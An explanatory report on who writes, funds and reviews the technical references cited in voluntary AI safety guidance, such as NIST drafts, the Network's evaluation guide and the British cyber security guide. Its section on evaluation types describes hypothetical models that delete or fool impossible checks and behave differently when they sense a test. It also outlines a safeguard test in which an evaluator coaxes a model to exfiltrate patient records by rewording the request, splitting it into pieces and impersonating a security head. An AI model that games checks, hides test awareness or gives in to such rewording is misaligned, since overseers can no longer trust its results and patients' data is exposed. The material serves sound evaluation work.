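# Who writes and funds the technical references cited in voluntary AI safety guidance

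## What are the technical references in voluntary AI guidance?

Voluntary AI safety guidance is advice that governments publish on how to build, test and release AI models. Nobody is legally required to follow it. Much of the technical detail is in the documents and software that the guidance cites. A typical example is *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide to the automated testing of language models, written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and it wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test AI models. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to work out why they are testing, what exactly they want to measure, and whether their test measures it before they run anything. For the detail, it refers them to NIST AI 800-2, a draft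 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency.

An evaluator in Nairobi who wants to follow the Network's advice therefore ends up reading an American draft. That draft is a technical reference, meaning a document or tool that guidance cites for a definition, method, test or threshold. A guidance document's own technical annexes also count.

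NIST cannot fine anyone for ignoring AI 800-2 because it is not a regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that wrote the document, gave "voluntary adoption" of consistent testing practices as its aim in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Under its old name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the same office wrote an earlier draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). The draft has seven objectives for developers who want to keep people from using their models to do deliberate harm. Developers may meet these objectives "in a manner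 they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks", and a company that adopted only half of the draft would break no law.

Some voluntary guidance is not public. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. What follows covers only guidance that governments have published, because outsiders cannot trace the references in unpublished texts.

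### Why guidance cites, and what for

The simplest reason to cite a document is that someone has already done the work. The Network presents its guide as a complement to existing documents, with more on the points that matter to third-party evaluators.

Scarce expertise is another reason to cite outside work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists it among the obstacles to judging misuse, because information about chemical or biological weapons may be closely guarded and a developer may have no one who can assess it. A small government office presumably has the same shortage in many subjects. Methods also change fast, and an office that copies one into its guidance has to reissue the guidance whenever the method changes. If it cites the method instead, it can leave the updates to the author. Agreement probably matters too, since ten members can all accept that evaluators should run several trials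 of each question but would take longer to agree on a particular number.

Citations can serve four purposes in such a document, and the first is to define a term. In its draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute took its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Under that definition, the model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) and must perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The definition determines which models the guidance covers. It excludes many smaller, specialised models, though the Institute admits that people can misuse those too. President Trump revoked the order in the same month that the draft came out, so the source of the definition no longer had any force. Some references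 are written mainly to define terms. In November 2026, for example, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, meant to give other standards and practice guides "a common language".

A citation can also supply a method. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance, but if they do this using the questions that produce the final score, the score comes out too high. The Network therefore advises splitting the questions into separate sets. Its rule of thumb is two to five questions for early experiments, roughly 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. It cites a blog post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body, for the fuller procedure.

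The third purpose of a reference is to name a tool. The Network mentions Inspect, which UK AISI built, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. Both are software packages that put questions to a model and log the answers, and both come with many public benchmarks (ready-made sets of test questions). This is convenient, but it means an evaluator who is short of time will probably start with whatever is in the package.

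Finally, a citation can support a claim. The U.S. AI Safety Institute writes that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply once an adversary rewords them, and cites a source in an endnote. Without the endnote, the advice would be the same, but readers would have less reason to believe it. Cited definitions, methods and tools matter more, because changing one changes what an evaluator does.

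### The kinds of document, and who approves them

A formal standard has the longest route to publication. Standards bodies, which are usually private organisations, write technical standards by consensus in committees. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies that vote on each draft. According to a guide to ISO's procedures (ISO, 2020), an approved draft goes straight to publication unless the committee has revised it significantly or made technical changes after the comments, in which case the members must also approve a final draft. Government documents routinely cite such standards. For example, NIST (2025), a report on NIST's programme for testing AI applications, cites several ISO standards.

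ISO committees also publish technical reports, which contain information but no requirements. A committee can approve one by simple majority. The name causes some confusion because companies and agencies also use it for their own papers, which no standards committee has reviewed.

The agency that writes a government draft also decides what to do with the comments on it. CAISI gave the public 60 days to respond to AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026, and NIST said that it did not plan to publish the responses. Princeton University published its own, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which is about research on the reliability of AI agents. In August 2026 NIST was still collecting comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a method for designing tests to suit an organisation's own aims. It said that it might release these comments, and it asked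 among other things for better definitions of the basic terms "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification". Some publications cite drafts before this process ends. The Network's bibliography, for example, lists the initial public draft of AI 800-2.

The remaining kinds need only private approval. A company approves its own papers. An industry group's report needs the group's approval, which usually means that of its staff and member firms. An evaluator's protocol is a written procedure for running a test, such as the *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* by METR, a non-profit that tests models. The evaluator decides when the protocol is ready to publish and can change it freely.

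An academic paper goes through peer review if it is submitted to a journal or conference. A preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and eleven of the 27 references the Network lists are preprints. The categories overlap because researchers at AI companies publish at academic conferences and government evaluators post preprints.

A document's approval process shows who had a chance to object before publication, but a light process does not make the document bad. A protocol from people who test models every week may well be better than a standard that spent three years in committee.

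### How much force a reference has

Standards have two kinds of references, normative and informative. A user must follow the normative references to comply with the standard. The stock wording used by ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, is that "some or all of their content constitutes requirements of this document". Informative references only help the reader. oneM2M, a partnership of standards bodies that writes specifications for connected devices, describes its normative references as "necessary for the application of the present document" and its informative references as possibly useful but "not required for conformance to the present document".

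If a standard cites a dated edition of another document, only that edition applies. If it gives no date, the latest version applies, including any amendments. An undated normative reference therefore lets one committee change the requirements of another committee's standard without the second committee voting.

The distinction between normative and informative references matters little within voluntary guidance, because nothing in the guidance is compulsory and all its references are in effect informative. But the formal standards it cites do contain requirements. A company that wants to claim conformity with one of these standards must also satisfy that standard's normative references, and European law attaches legal consequences to following certain "harmonised" standards.

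Agencies also try to limit what readers infer from a citation. NIST AI 800-1 has a disclaimer below its contents list that identifying any equipment, software or materials in the draft does not imply recommendation or endorsement by NIST, or mean that they are the best available. The disclaimer applies only to products, so it does not cover the definition of a dual-use foundation model or the choice of objectives, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute plainly does recommend. Even for products its effect is limited, because a reader who needs a tool and finds two in an official document has learned about those two and no others.

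### What the tests test

The references that matter most for AI safety describe evaluations, a term that covers several things. Suppose a clinic's appointment software has a bug that books two patients into the same slot, and a model has to fix the code so that twenty automatic checks pass.

A capability evaluation measures whether the model can do this. The evaluator gives it clear instructions, good tools and several attempts, then reports how often the repair works. The Network calls this way of bringing out a model's full ability "capability elicitation". It matters because a badly written prompt can hide a skill the model has.

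A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives or cheats. An evaluator might give the model a coding task with twenty checks, one of which is impossible to pass honestly. The evaluator then counts how often the model reports the problem, deletes the check, or writes code that recognises the check and returns the expected answer.

In a safeguard evaluation, the evaluator plays the attacker and asks the model to add a hidden function that copies patients' records to an outside address. The developer's protections should stop this. The evaluator tries to get past them by rewording the request, breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, and posing as the clinic's head of security, and records how much effort it takes.

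An alignment evaluation tests whether the model acts as its developers and users intend. The clinic would want to be told about a check that cannot pass. It would certainly not want the model to fix the double bookings by cancelling the second patient's appointment, even though no written instruction forbids it. Most alignment evaluations are propensity evaluations, but the evaluator also has to decide what the clinic intends before scoring anything.

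Another kind of evaluation is an uplift study, which would give the repair to two groups of programmers, one with the model and one without, and compare the results. NIST's newest draft on evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers these studies and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". NIST changed its wording after President Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as described in The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

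A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on the others. A model might repair the clinic's software in 95 attempts out of 100 and still cheat on most of the impossible checks. A weak model may look honest only because it can't find a way to cheat. Cheating is what a propensity evaluation measures, but it spoils the measurement in a capability evaluation, so the Network advises capability evaluators to cut off internet access where the task does not need it, isolate the test environment and search the transcripts for shortcuts. Elicitation causes a similar problem, since an evaluator who keeps rewording the prompt until the model succeeds may also change how the model is inclined to behave. So a sound reference on capability testing, which is most of what the Network's guide covers, is not automatically a sound reference for alignment testing.

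All these tests depend on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. The Network asks evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure, explain why their tasks and scores capture it, measure its parts separately, and state the limits. Suppose the evaluator at the clinic wants to measure honesty and counts only deleted checks. A model that leaves every check in place but writes code to fool them gets a perfect score. Counting both behaviors fixes this, but the model may also behave well because something in the prompt suggests a test. This is a problem of external validity, which is whether the result holds outside the test. The Network warns that a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this awareness is still an open research problem.

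The Network notes that automatic scoring can also push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they wanted to know. Deleted checks are easy to count, but judging whether the model did what the clinic wanted takes a person, or another model that someone has compared with human judges.

An evaluator can follow all of this advice and still not know how many impossible checks to set, how much cheating is too much, or whose interpretation of the clinic's intentions to use. The guidance may leave these choices to the documents it cites, which may or may not settle them. Who produces these references, and do they specify what counts as an adequate test?

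## Which documents does the guidance cite?

Governments wrote many of the references cited in three guidance documents that have public reference lists. The documents are the Network's guide to automated testing, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft on misuse (AI 800-1), and the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (January 2025). The last explains how organisations can follow the British government's voluntary code for securing AI systems. The government commissioned the guide, and Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, wrote it.

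### The count

Each work counts once per document, however often the document cites it. If an organisation published a work under its own name, the work counts under that organisation. If the reference lists only people, the work counts under the first author's employer, so a paper with an Oxford researcher as first author is a university work even if its other authors are government scientists. Research centres inside universities count as universities.

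The table does not count every reference. The Network discusses the testing tools Inspect and Moonshot but leaves them out of its bibliography, so the table excludes them. For AI 800-1, the table covers the 111 endnotes, which contain 123 distinct works, but omits the footnotes and one web link with no author or title. For the British guide, it covers the list headed "References" but omits documents that appear only in the text and a separate list of related standards.

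| Who wrote the work | Network guide, whole bibliography | Network guide, works its text refers to | AI 800-1 | British guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or international body | 13 | 9 | 38 | 8 |
| Standards body | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| AI developer | 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Industry or professional group | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Non-profit evaluator, think tank or other non-profit | 3 | 2 | 26 | 1 |
| University | 7 | 4 | 33 | 0 |
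| Other | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 15 | 123 | 16 |

Three documents are not a representative sample. All of them are in English, two date from the same month, and AI 800-1 has almost three times as many references as the other two together. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For example, the Partnership on AI counts here as a non-profit, although technology companies founded it, and so does MITRE, although it runs research centres for the US government. Different choices would move a few entries between rows, but governments would still be the largest group in each document.

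Standards bodies wrote only five of the 166 works. Three are reports from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), of a type that contains no requirements. The other two are full international standards, neither of which covers how to test a model. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms, and ISO/IEC 27001 is about how an organisation manages information security.

AI developers have a larger share, but almost all of it is in AI 800-1. Google and Google DeepMind account for six of the 15 works there and OpenAI for four. These works include system cards, which are company reports on a model's tests and risks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also cites a critic's blog post on whether OpenAI's tests for chemical and biological risks are clear enough.

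Counting by first author understates how much UK AISI contributed to the Network's bibliography and how often the same people appear in it. UK AISI led six of the 27 works. Cozmin Ududec, a UK AISI researcher, is an author of seven, four of which have a first author at a university. Altogether, UK AISI or its staff contributed to at least ten. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton is an author of five, including two with Ududec that have a Princeton first author.

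### References that tell an evaluator what to do

The Network lists 27 references but never mentions twelve of them in its text, including all three papers whose first authors work at AI developers. Two of these are by teams led from Microsoft and one is by a team led from Google DeepMind. The unmentioned references may still have influenced the guidance. The Microsoft papers treat evaluation as a measurement problem of the sort social scientists face, and the Network's advice to define a "measurement construct" fits that approach. Another of the twelve, *Measuring what Matters* by Andrew Bean and colleagues, is about construct validity in benchmarks, and the Network's checklist on that subject probably draws on it. But readers can't tell from the text which advice came from which paper.

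The text cites the other fifteen, and the Network refers evaluators to nine of them for more detail on topics the guide covers. NIST AI 800-2 is mentioned ten times before the bibliography, far more than any other document. The Network relies on it for more detail on choosing benchmarks, adjusting prompts, scoring answers and writing the code. Posts from UK AISI cover elicitation, rubrics (written criteria for grading open-ended answers) and how scores rise when a model can use more computing on each answer. The *Starter Kit* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has more on how many trials to run and which kind of automatic grader to use. A NIST post covers models that cheat on tests.

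Governments wrote eight of these nine works. The ninth, a Princeton-led paper on reading test logs, has UK AISI co-authors. Evaluators who follow the links for practical detail will therefore nearly always find something a member of the Network wrote. This is expected because the guide grew out of members' work, but it means the references add less outside scrutiny than one would expect from a bibliography of 27 items.

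The guide cites outside authors for most of the subjects it leaves out. For tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out many steps on their own, the Network refers readers to AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two university-led papers. It refers them to the think tank RAND for uplift studies and to another Princeton-led paper for "open-world" evaluations. METR's and RAND's methods cover gaps in the official guidance, at least for now. The Network could cite a government text on uplift, NIST's November draft, in its next edition. Official guidance on agents may follow, because UK AISI expects members to agree on further best practices with particular attention to agentic capabilities.

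The Network also excludes propensity evaluations, safeguard testing and expert assessment of specialised tasks, and gives no references for them. It offers only a one-sentence definition of propensity evaluations, which test, for example, whether a model tends to deceive its users.

The endnotes of AI 800-1 are more mixed. Many only support a statement. For instance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cites a 2022 DeepMind paper for the claim that more training data or computing power can improve a model's performance. Removing the paper would not change what a developer has to do. Other endnotes cite works meant for use, including NIST's catalogue of security controls, METR's guidelines on elicitation, MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of hacking techniques, and two software packages for running tests, Inspect and METR's Vivaria.

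The endnotes also cite seven benchmarks, on subjects ranging from graduate-level science to finding flaws in software. University researchers led four of them, and the other three came from a non-profit laboratory, a security company and an individual researcher. Governments wrote none of the benchmarks, though much of the surrounding procedure in the document is official.

Inspect contains a similar mixture. Its companion collection, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI, and covers a broad range of open benchmarks. A document that mentions Inspect therefore gives evaluators easy access to hundreds of tests without having to list their authors in its bibliography. The table understates this material because it counts Inspect as one government work in AI 800-1.

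In the British guide, the most practical references are lists of attacks. Sotiropoulos gives common examples, such as feeding a model corrupted training data, and refers readers to NIST, MITRE and OWASP's AI Exchange for complete taxonomies. OWASP is a security community that also wrote two other works on the reference list. These lists matter because a company is unlikely to test its system against an attack it has never heard of. Organisations may also meet the code's provisions in ways the guide doesn't describe, and the guide contains no method for checking that they have done so.

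### Where the 70–80 per cent comes from

The Network advises developers to tune on 70–80 per cent of the test questions and keep the rest for the final score. This advice is useful for seeing what a reference contributes because it combines a general rule, to keep the two sets separate, with a specific ratio.

Separating the questions used to choose a prompt from those used to report a score has a sound statistical basis. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50 per cent and an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on the same 100 questions. Each score will differ from 50 a little by chance. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 scores would average about 59, so reporting it would overstate the model's ability by about nine points. In practice the errors are correlated, because the model and the questions stay the same, so the overstatement would be smaller. Testing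 the chosen prompt on fresh questions removes the overstatement. The Network calls a failure to use fresh questions "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation", though it cites no survey or experiment to show how common the mistake is.

The guide gives no evidence for the ratio. The Network adds in a footnote that the absolute number of questions usually matters more than the ratio, and that an evaluator with a very large set does not need to use 70–80 per cent of it for tuning.

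For the fuller procedure, the Network cites UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a blog post dated 16 July 2025 in the institute's list of *Science of Evaluations* posts. The post describes how UK AISI's evaluation scientists spent two months standardising their elicitation experiments, which the institute calls "part science, part craft". It recommends running a pilot study and avoiding data leakage, which is when test questions influence the preparation. To show that elicitation is worth doing, UK AISI cites research that the gains can be comparable to using five to twenty times as much computing power in training, but this result has no bearing on how to divide the questions. The post contains no percentages, though it links to a longer checklist that may be the source of the figures. It also reports no experiment comparing one split with another.

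The other reference for this part of the guide is AI 800-2. NIST describes its practices as preliminary. They come from CAISI's experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations and from continuing measurement research at NIST and elsewhere. That is a reasonable basis for advice, but it again relies on experience.

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines, which AI 800-1 cites, had already recommended separate development and test sets. They advise evaluators to look for the main causes of failure on the development set, fix what they can, and only then run the test. Evaluators must not correct "real" weaknesses that remain at test time. If a failure is "spurious", meaning that it reveals little about the model's ability, they can patch it by hand, fix and rerun it, or even count it as a success. An evaluator who allows such repairs could report a higher score than one who leaves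 the final run alone, even if both used separate sets. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses.

Researchers have studied the more general problem of how to divide test data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of this research, covers studies in which reusing the same data led to overfitting and others in which the ranking of systems changed with the split. It concludes that the split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation and that "there is no one right answer". The reporting questions in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) are compatible with that conclusion, since evaluators must explain how they separated their data and why that suits their aim but need not use a particular ratio.

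The ratio makes the final score less precise, because a benchmark of 100 questions leaves only about 25 for it. If a model gets half of those right, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 20 points in either direction. A model that scores 72 per cent has only three more correct answers than one that scores 60 per cent, and that difference could easily be luck. Swapping the proportions would leave 75 questions for the final score and cut the margin to about 11 points.

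The figures look like a convention from machine learning, where developers often train a model on about 80 per cent of their data and test it on the rest. Training sets a huge number of parameters and needs as much data as possible, but choosing between a few prompts usually needs much less. If the Network did borrow the convention, the original reason for it applies poorly here. The final score is imprecise if the benchmark is small, and the ratio is unnecessary under the Network's own footnote if the benchmark is very large. The ratio may suit some benchmarks in between, but the guide does not give their size.

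Someone new to testing is still better off with a rough split than with none, and the Network asks evaluators to document whatever they choose. The danger is that a later document will cite the Network for "70–80 per cent" and leave out the footnote.

### When governments cite one another

That could happen quickly, because the same material already appears under several governments' names. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the Network's guide to Australian readers in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). Singapore's AI Safety Institute also hosts the guide. Someone who found the split on both websites might think two governments had independently reached the same conclusion, when they had published the same text.

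*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED), cites both NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guide and presents its proposals as consistent with them. These three sources are not independent, because the Network's guide builds on AI 800-2, Canada belongs to the Network, and the post is part of a series by Network members. According to NIST, CAISI founded the Network in November 2024. A mistake in AI 800-2 could pass into the Network's guide and from there into national advice, and each new citation would make it look better supported.

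A second source adds evidence when its author has checked the claim in a way that could have proved it wrong. In the endnotes of AI 800-1, for example, the U.S. AI Safety Institute cites both DeepMind's 2022 paper on how performance improves with computing power and data and an attempt by the research organisation Epoch AI to replicate part of it. Epoch AI reconstructed data from the paper's charts, refitted one of DeepMind's formulas, and found that the published estimates did not fit the data well. Several institutes could run a comparable check on the 70–80 per cent split by trying different ratios on their own benchmarks and publishing the results, including any that favoured a different ratio.

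The Princeton University researchers' comment on AI 800-2 drew on their own paper about the reliability of AI agents. In July the Network cited that paper as further reading on agents. If the final version of AI 800-2 cites it too, the paper will have two official citations from bodies that share a member and received the same research. It may well deserve both, but the number of citations isn't a good measure of how many people have tested its conclusions.

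Shared authorship has some advantages. Staff from ten members could object to the Network's guide, and they would probably have noticed advice that was unworkable in their own testing. Common methods also make it easier to compare results between countries. The members did not hide their disagreements, either. In an account of an earlier round of discussions, UK AISI listed what evaluators should prioritise when money and staff are short as an open question, and the question remains open in the Network's July guide. This makes it more credible that the members agreed on other points, such as keeping test questions separate, although they had all read the same drafts.

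Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, argue that policymakers invoke AI evaluations as though they were standards, implying that the evaluations rest on consensus, deliberation and expertise. Repeated citation can likewise make a figure that began as one team's habit look as if a committee had examined it.

Sotiropoulos cites three ETSI reports in the British guide and describes plans to submit the guide to ETSI and to base a global ETSI standard on the British code. If a later British document cites that standard in support of the code, the standard it cites will itself be based on the code.

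## How do governments get their technical documents written?

The British guide started as a job for one consultant. NIST's own staff wrote AI 800-2. The European Commission put the design of its tests out to tender. Outside experts led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks). These routes differ in who writes the text, who pays, who can object and how much outsiders can find out afterwards.

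| | British guide | NIST AI 800-2 | EU tests | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | One consultant | NIST staff | Non-profits and consultancies | Independent chairs and vice-chairs |
| Who pays | UK science department | NIST | European Commission | European Commission, at least for support work |
| Who reviews | Government officials | Anyone who sends comments | The Commission's AI Office | More than 1,000 participants |
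| What is public | Author's name and final text | Draft, but not the comments | The call and several winners, but not the new tests | Drafts and final text |

### A consultant writes the British guide

In summer 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), Britain's science ministry, asked for views on its plans for AI cyber security. Respondents commonly said organisations would need more help to put the proposed code into practice, according to DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). The department hired John Sotiropoulos to write a guide. Officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, reviewed each version, and DSIT published the code and the guide on 31 January 2025.

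In its announcement, DSIT doesn't give Sotiropoulos's fee or say whether anyone else competed for the work. Two other contracts give a rough idea of what the department pays for expertise. It awarded the non-profit SaferAI a contract worth about £64,000, without a competition, to review how UK AISI assesses risk (contract notice, *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*). It is also paying Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to deliver the 2025/2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which includes finding and recruiting the experts (contract notice, *International Resource*, 2025). Sotiropoulos recommends an earlier edition of that report for staff training, so one text commissioned by the British government cites another.

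In August 2025 the department again sought outside expertise to "build out guidance" on how firms can measure, evaluate and reduce the risks of deploying AI, according to Tenderbase (2025), a site that copies procurement notices.

Sotiropoulos also helps lead the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of the main security risks in software that uses large language models. DSIT mentions this role on its website, but the credit line in the guide gives only his job at Kainos. Someone who reads only the guide therefore doesn't learn that its author helps run one of the projects it recommends.

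Sotiropoulos includes OWASP works in his reference list and many more OWASP references in his tables of examples. He includes the OWASP Top 10 or its newsletter among the suggested resources for each of the five provisions under the code's first principle, on making staff aware of threats. He suggests that a small organisation can keep its training current by noting developments such as a new version of the Top 10. He also lists the Top 10 beside his advice to check that an AI system suits the needs of the business, where it seems less useful.

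None of this makes the advice wrong. The Top 10 is free, and a specialist with no connection to OWASP might well have chosen it. Sotiropoulos also repeatedly cites the NCSC, MITRE and Britain's data protection regulator. But authors tend to recommend what they know best, and readers can only allow for that if they know what the author works on. DSIT could have copied the relevant sentence from its website into the guide.

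The officials who reviewed each version also missed at least one mistake. A link that should lead to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's general guide to managing AI risks, points to a downloads folder on somebody's computer. The mistake does little harm because the correct link is also there, but it looks as though nobody clicked on every reference before publication. A reviewer would have to do at least that to check that each source supports the advice.

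### The guide and the code go to ETSI

When DSIT published the two texts, it already knew the numbers of their planned ETSI versions. The code would become a technical specification, TS 104 223, and the guide would become a technical report, TR 104 128. Of the two types, only technical specifications contain requirements. The ETSI committee that drafts either type of document can also approve it.

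ETSI published the new version of the code in April 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It published the guide in May, no more than four months after the British original, as *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

ETSI's changes to the guide's introduction and structure are mostly editorial. The first sentence is almost identical in both versions, including the odd claim that the growth of AI "has further reiterated the need" for tailored security requirements. ETSI cut the remarks about the British code and its future as a standard, and replaced Sotiropoulos's references to implementing "the Code" with references to TS 104 223. The guide still has thirteen principles, although "Design Your AI System for Security" is now "Design the AI System for Security". It also still has five provisions on staff awareness, and the one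 that was 1.2.2 is now 5.1.1-2.2.

Other differences follow from ETSI's house rules. ETSI forbids the word "must" in its documents except in direct citations, so it couldn't keep Sotiropoulos's remark that training "must keep up to date". Its list of informative references runs to about five pages, far longer than the British one. ETSI also added an annex that maps design and organisation principles to the committee's field, the security of AI.

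ETSI changed the credit more than the content. In the foreword, it says its Technical Committee Securing Artificial Intelligence produced the report, without mentioning Sotiropoulos, Kainos or the British government. According to ETSI, the committee includes cyber security experts and representatives of international organisations and government bodies. The committee's approval means that these people had a chance to object, but not that they developed the advice from scratch.

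In December 2025 ETSI reissued the code, but not the guide, as a European Standard, EN 304 223, with its title unchanged. A committee can't approve a European Standard alone, so national standards bodies hold a public enquiry and vote on the draft, then publish the result as a national standard. In Slovenia, for example, the enquiry closed on 30 November 2025 and the national version came out on 6 January 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ETSI's standard.

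During the enquiry, people outside the committee could object only to the requirements. The guide, which contains the worked examples and recommended resources, had a single named author and a lighter review. It was published as a technical report, without a national vote.

WiredGov, a site that carries British government announcements, reported that the government would soon update its code to match the European Standard EN 304 223, and DSIT had already promised to make the guide mirror ETSI's version. WiredGov names two sources for the standard: the British code, and a set of guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, the American cyber security agency. Since the NCSC also reviewed the British guide, a British code that matches the standard will draw a good deal on the NCSC's own earlier advice.

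Sotiropoulos left the methods for checking compliance to the standards bodies, which write them through a separate process. ETSI is developing one as TS 104 216. Whoever drafts it will have more influence over what companies do than Sotiropoulos had, because companies can't replace an assessor's checklist with their own solutions, as they can with the guide's examples.

### NIST's staff write their own drafts

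NIST pays its own employees to write its drafts, so the agency is clearly responsible for the text. Its announcement of AI 800-2 doesn't name the AI organisations that CAISI worked with, which makes it harder to tell where the advice came from. Anthropic and OpenAI are likely candidates, since both signed agreements in August 2024 that let the office test their models.

Companies can influence a draft without writing any of it, through what government staff learn from testing their models. Suppose CAISI's staff had learned from one company's model that running each question three times gives a stable score. If the draft advised three runs, readers would assume the advice applied to models in general. An evaluator with a more erratic model would get unreliable scores and have no way of knowing why the number was three. This influence isn't improper, because the alternative is advice from people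 who have never tested a leading model. But it makes the comment period more important, because that is when people whose experience differs can say so.

NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff who evaluate models, but it also asked for comments from business decision-makers and procurement specialists who read the results. Among other things, it asked which of its practices are already established and which are only emerging, and whether anything in the draft is incorrect.

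NIST doesn't plan to publish the answers, but it warned that every email and attachment might be subject to public disclosure, so a journalist could request them. Without the answers, outsiders will be able to compare the draft with the final version, as they can with the two drafts of AI 800-1, but they won't see who asked for each change.

NIST also has a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and non-profits, which it set up in February 2024 to help with its work on AI safety. The consortium would be an obvious place to draft or review guidance, but NIST doesn't credit it in the announcement of AI 800-2, so it's unclear whether or how it contributed to that draft.

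NIST wrote AI 200-2, the TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026, because its own AI Risk Management Framework calls for a methodology for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Its method has four stages, and the finished assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". The announcement mentions neither CAISI nor any work with AI companies.

The rules for comments were different too. NIST may release the comments on AI 200-2, so it asked people to leave out proprietary information. It gave no reason for treating the two drafts differently. Because NIST had warned both groups that their comments could become public, a cautious company would not have admitted on either draft that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data, even if it would have done so in private, where competitors couldn't read about it. NIST would therefore lose little by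 publishing the comments on AI 800-2 with the sensitive passages removed, or at least a list of the main requests and its answers to them.

NIST also said that its staff may use AI to summarise or analyse the comments on AI 200-2, which is understandable if there are hundreds of them. But a summary can easily omit an unusual objection, and if NIST doesn't release the original comments, only the person who raised the objection could notice that it's missing.

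### The House letter about outside research

Civil servants who write their own drafts still depend on other people's research, and sometimes their agency pays for it. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) describes a letter about such funding at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then only a few weeks old. A bipartisan group from the US House science committee, led by its Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, sent the letter to Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, on 14 December 2023. They praised NIST's work on AI but worried that the new institute might fund outside organisations whose research wasn't transparent, and they asked how it would choose and oversee them.

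The letter followed reports that NIST planned a research partnership with the think tank RAND. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report on the letter, the lawmakers criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process for its planned grants. They also doubted the quality of the research and complained that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy". The report describes RAND as having ties to technology billionaires and the AI industry.

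The lawmakers also wrote that experts disagreed about how to measure AI safety or even define it, according to a WIRED article that AIPressRoom reposted. This makes the choice of grant recipient more important than it would be in a settled field, because when laboratories define "safe" differently, an agency that chooses a laboratory also chooses its definition.

NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had received the letter and said it would "respond through the appropriate channels", but she gave the public no information about RAND. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for information on standards for evaluating AI models and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. WIRED couldn't tell whether the request was a response to the letter.

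The letter is evidence of a poor process, but it isn't evidence of bad research, because the lawmakers were objecting to a plan. A grant awarded without competition can still go to the best candidate. RAND knows the subject, and the Network now refers evaluators to its work on uplift studies. But a competition would have forced NIST to write down what it wanted and why it chose the winner. Without those records, outsiders who later find a grant recipient's method in a NIST draft can't tell whether NIST looked at other methods.

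### The European Commission buys its tests

The European Commission held a competition for writing tests of general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to these models, and the Act lets it evaluate them itself. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability or require its developer to reduce a risk. The tests are therefore tools for enforcing a law, but they are relevant here because some of the organisations that write them also write voluntary guidance.

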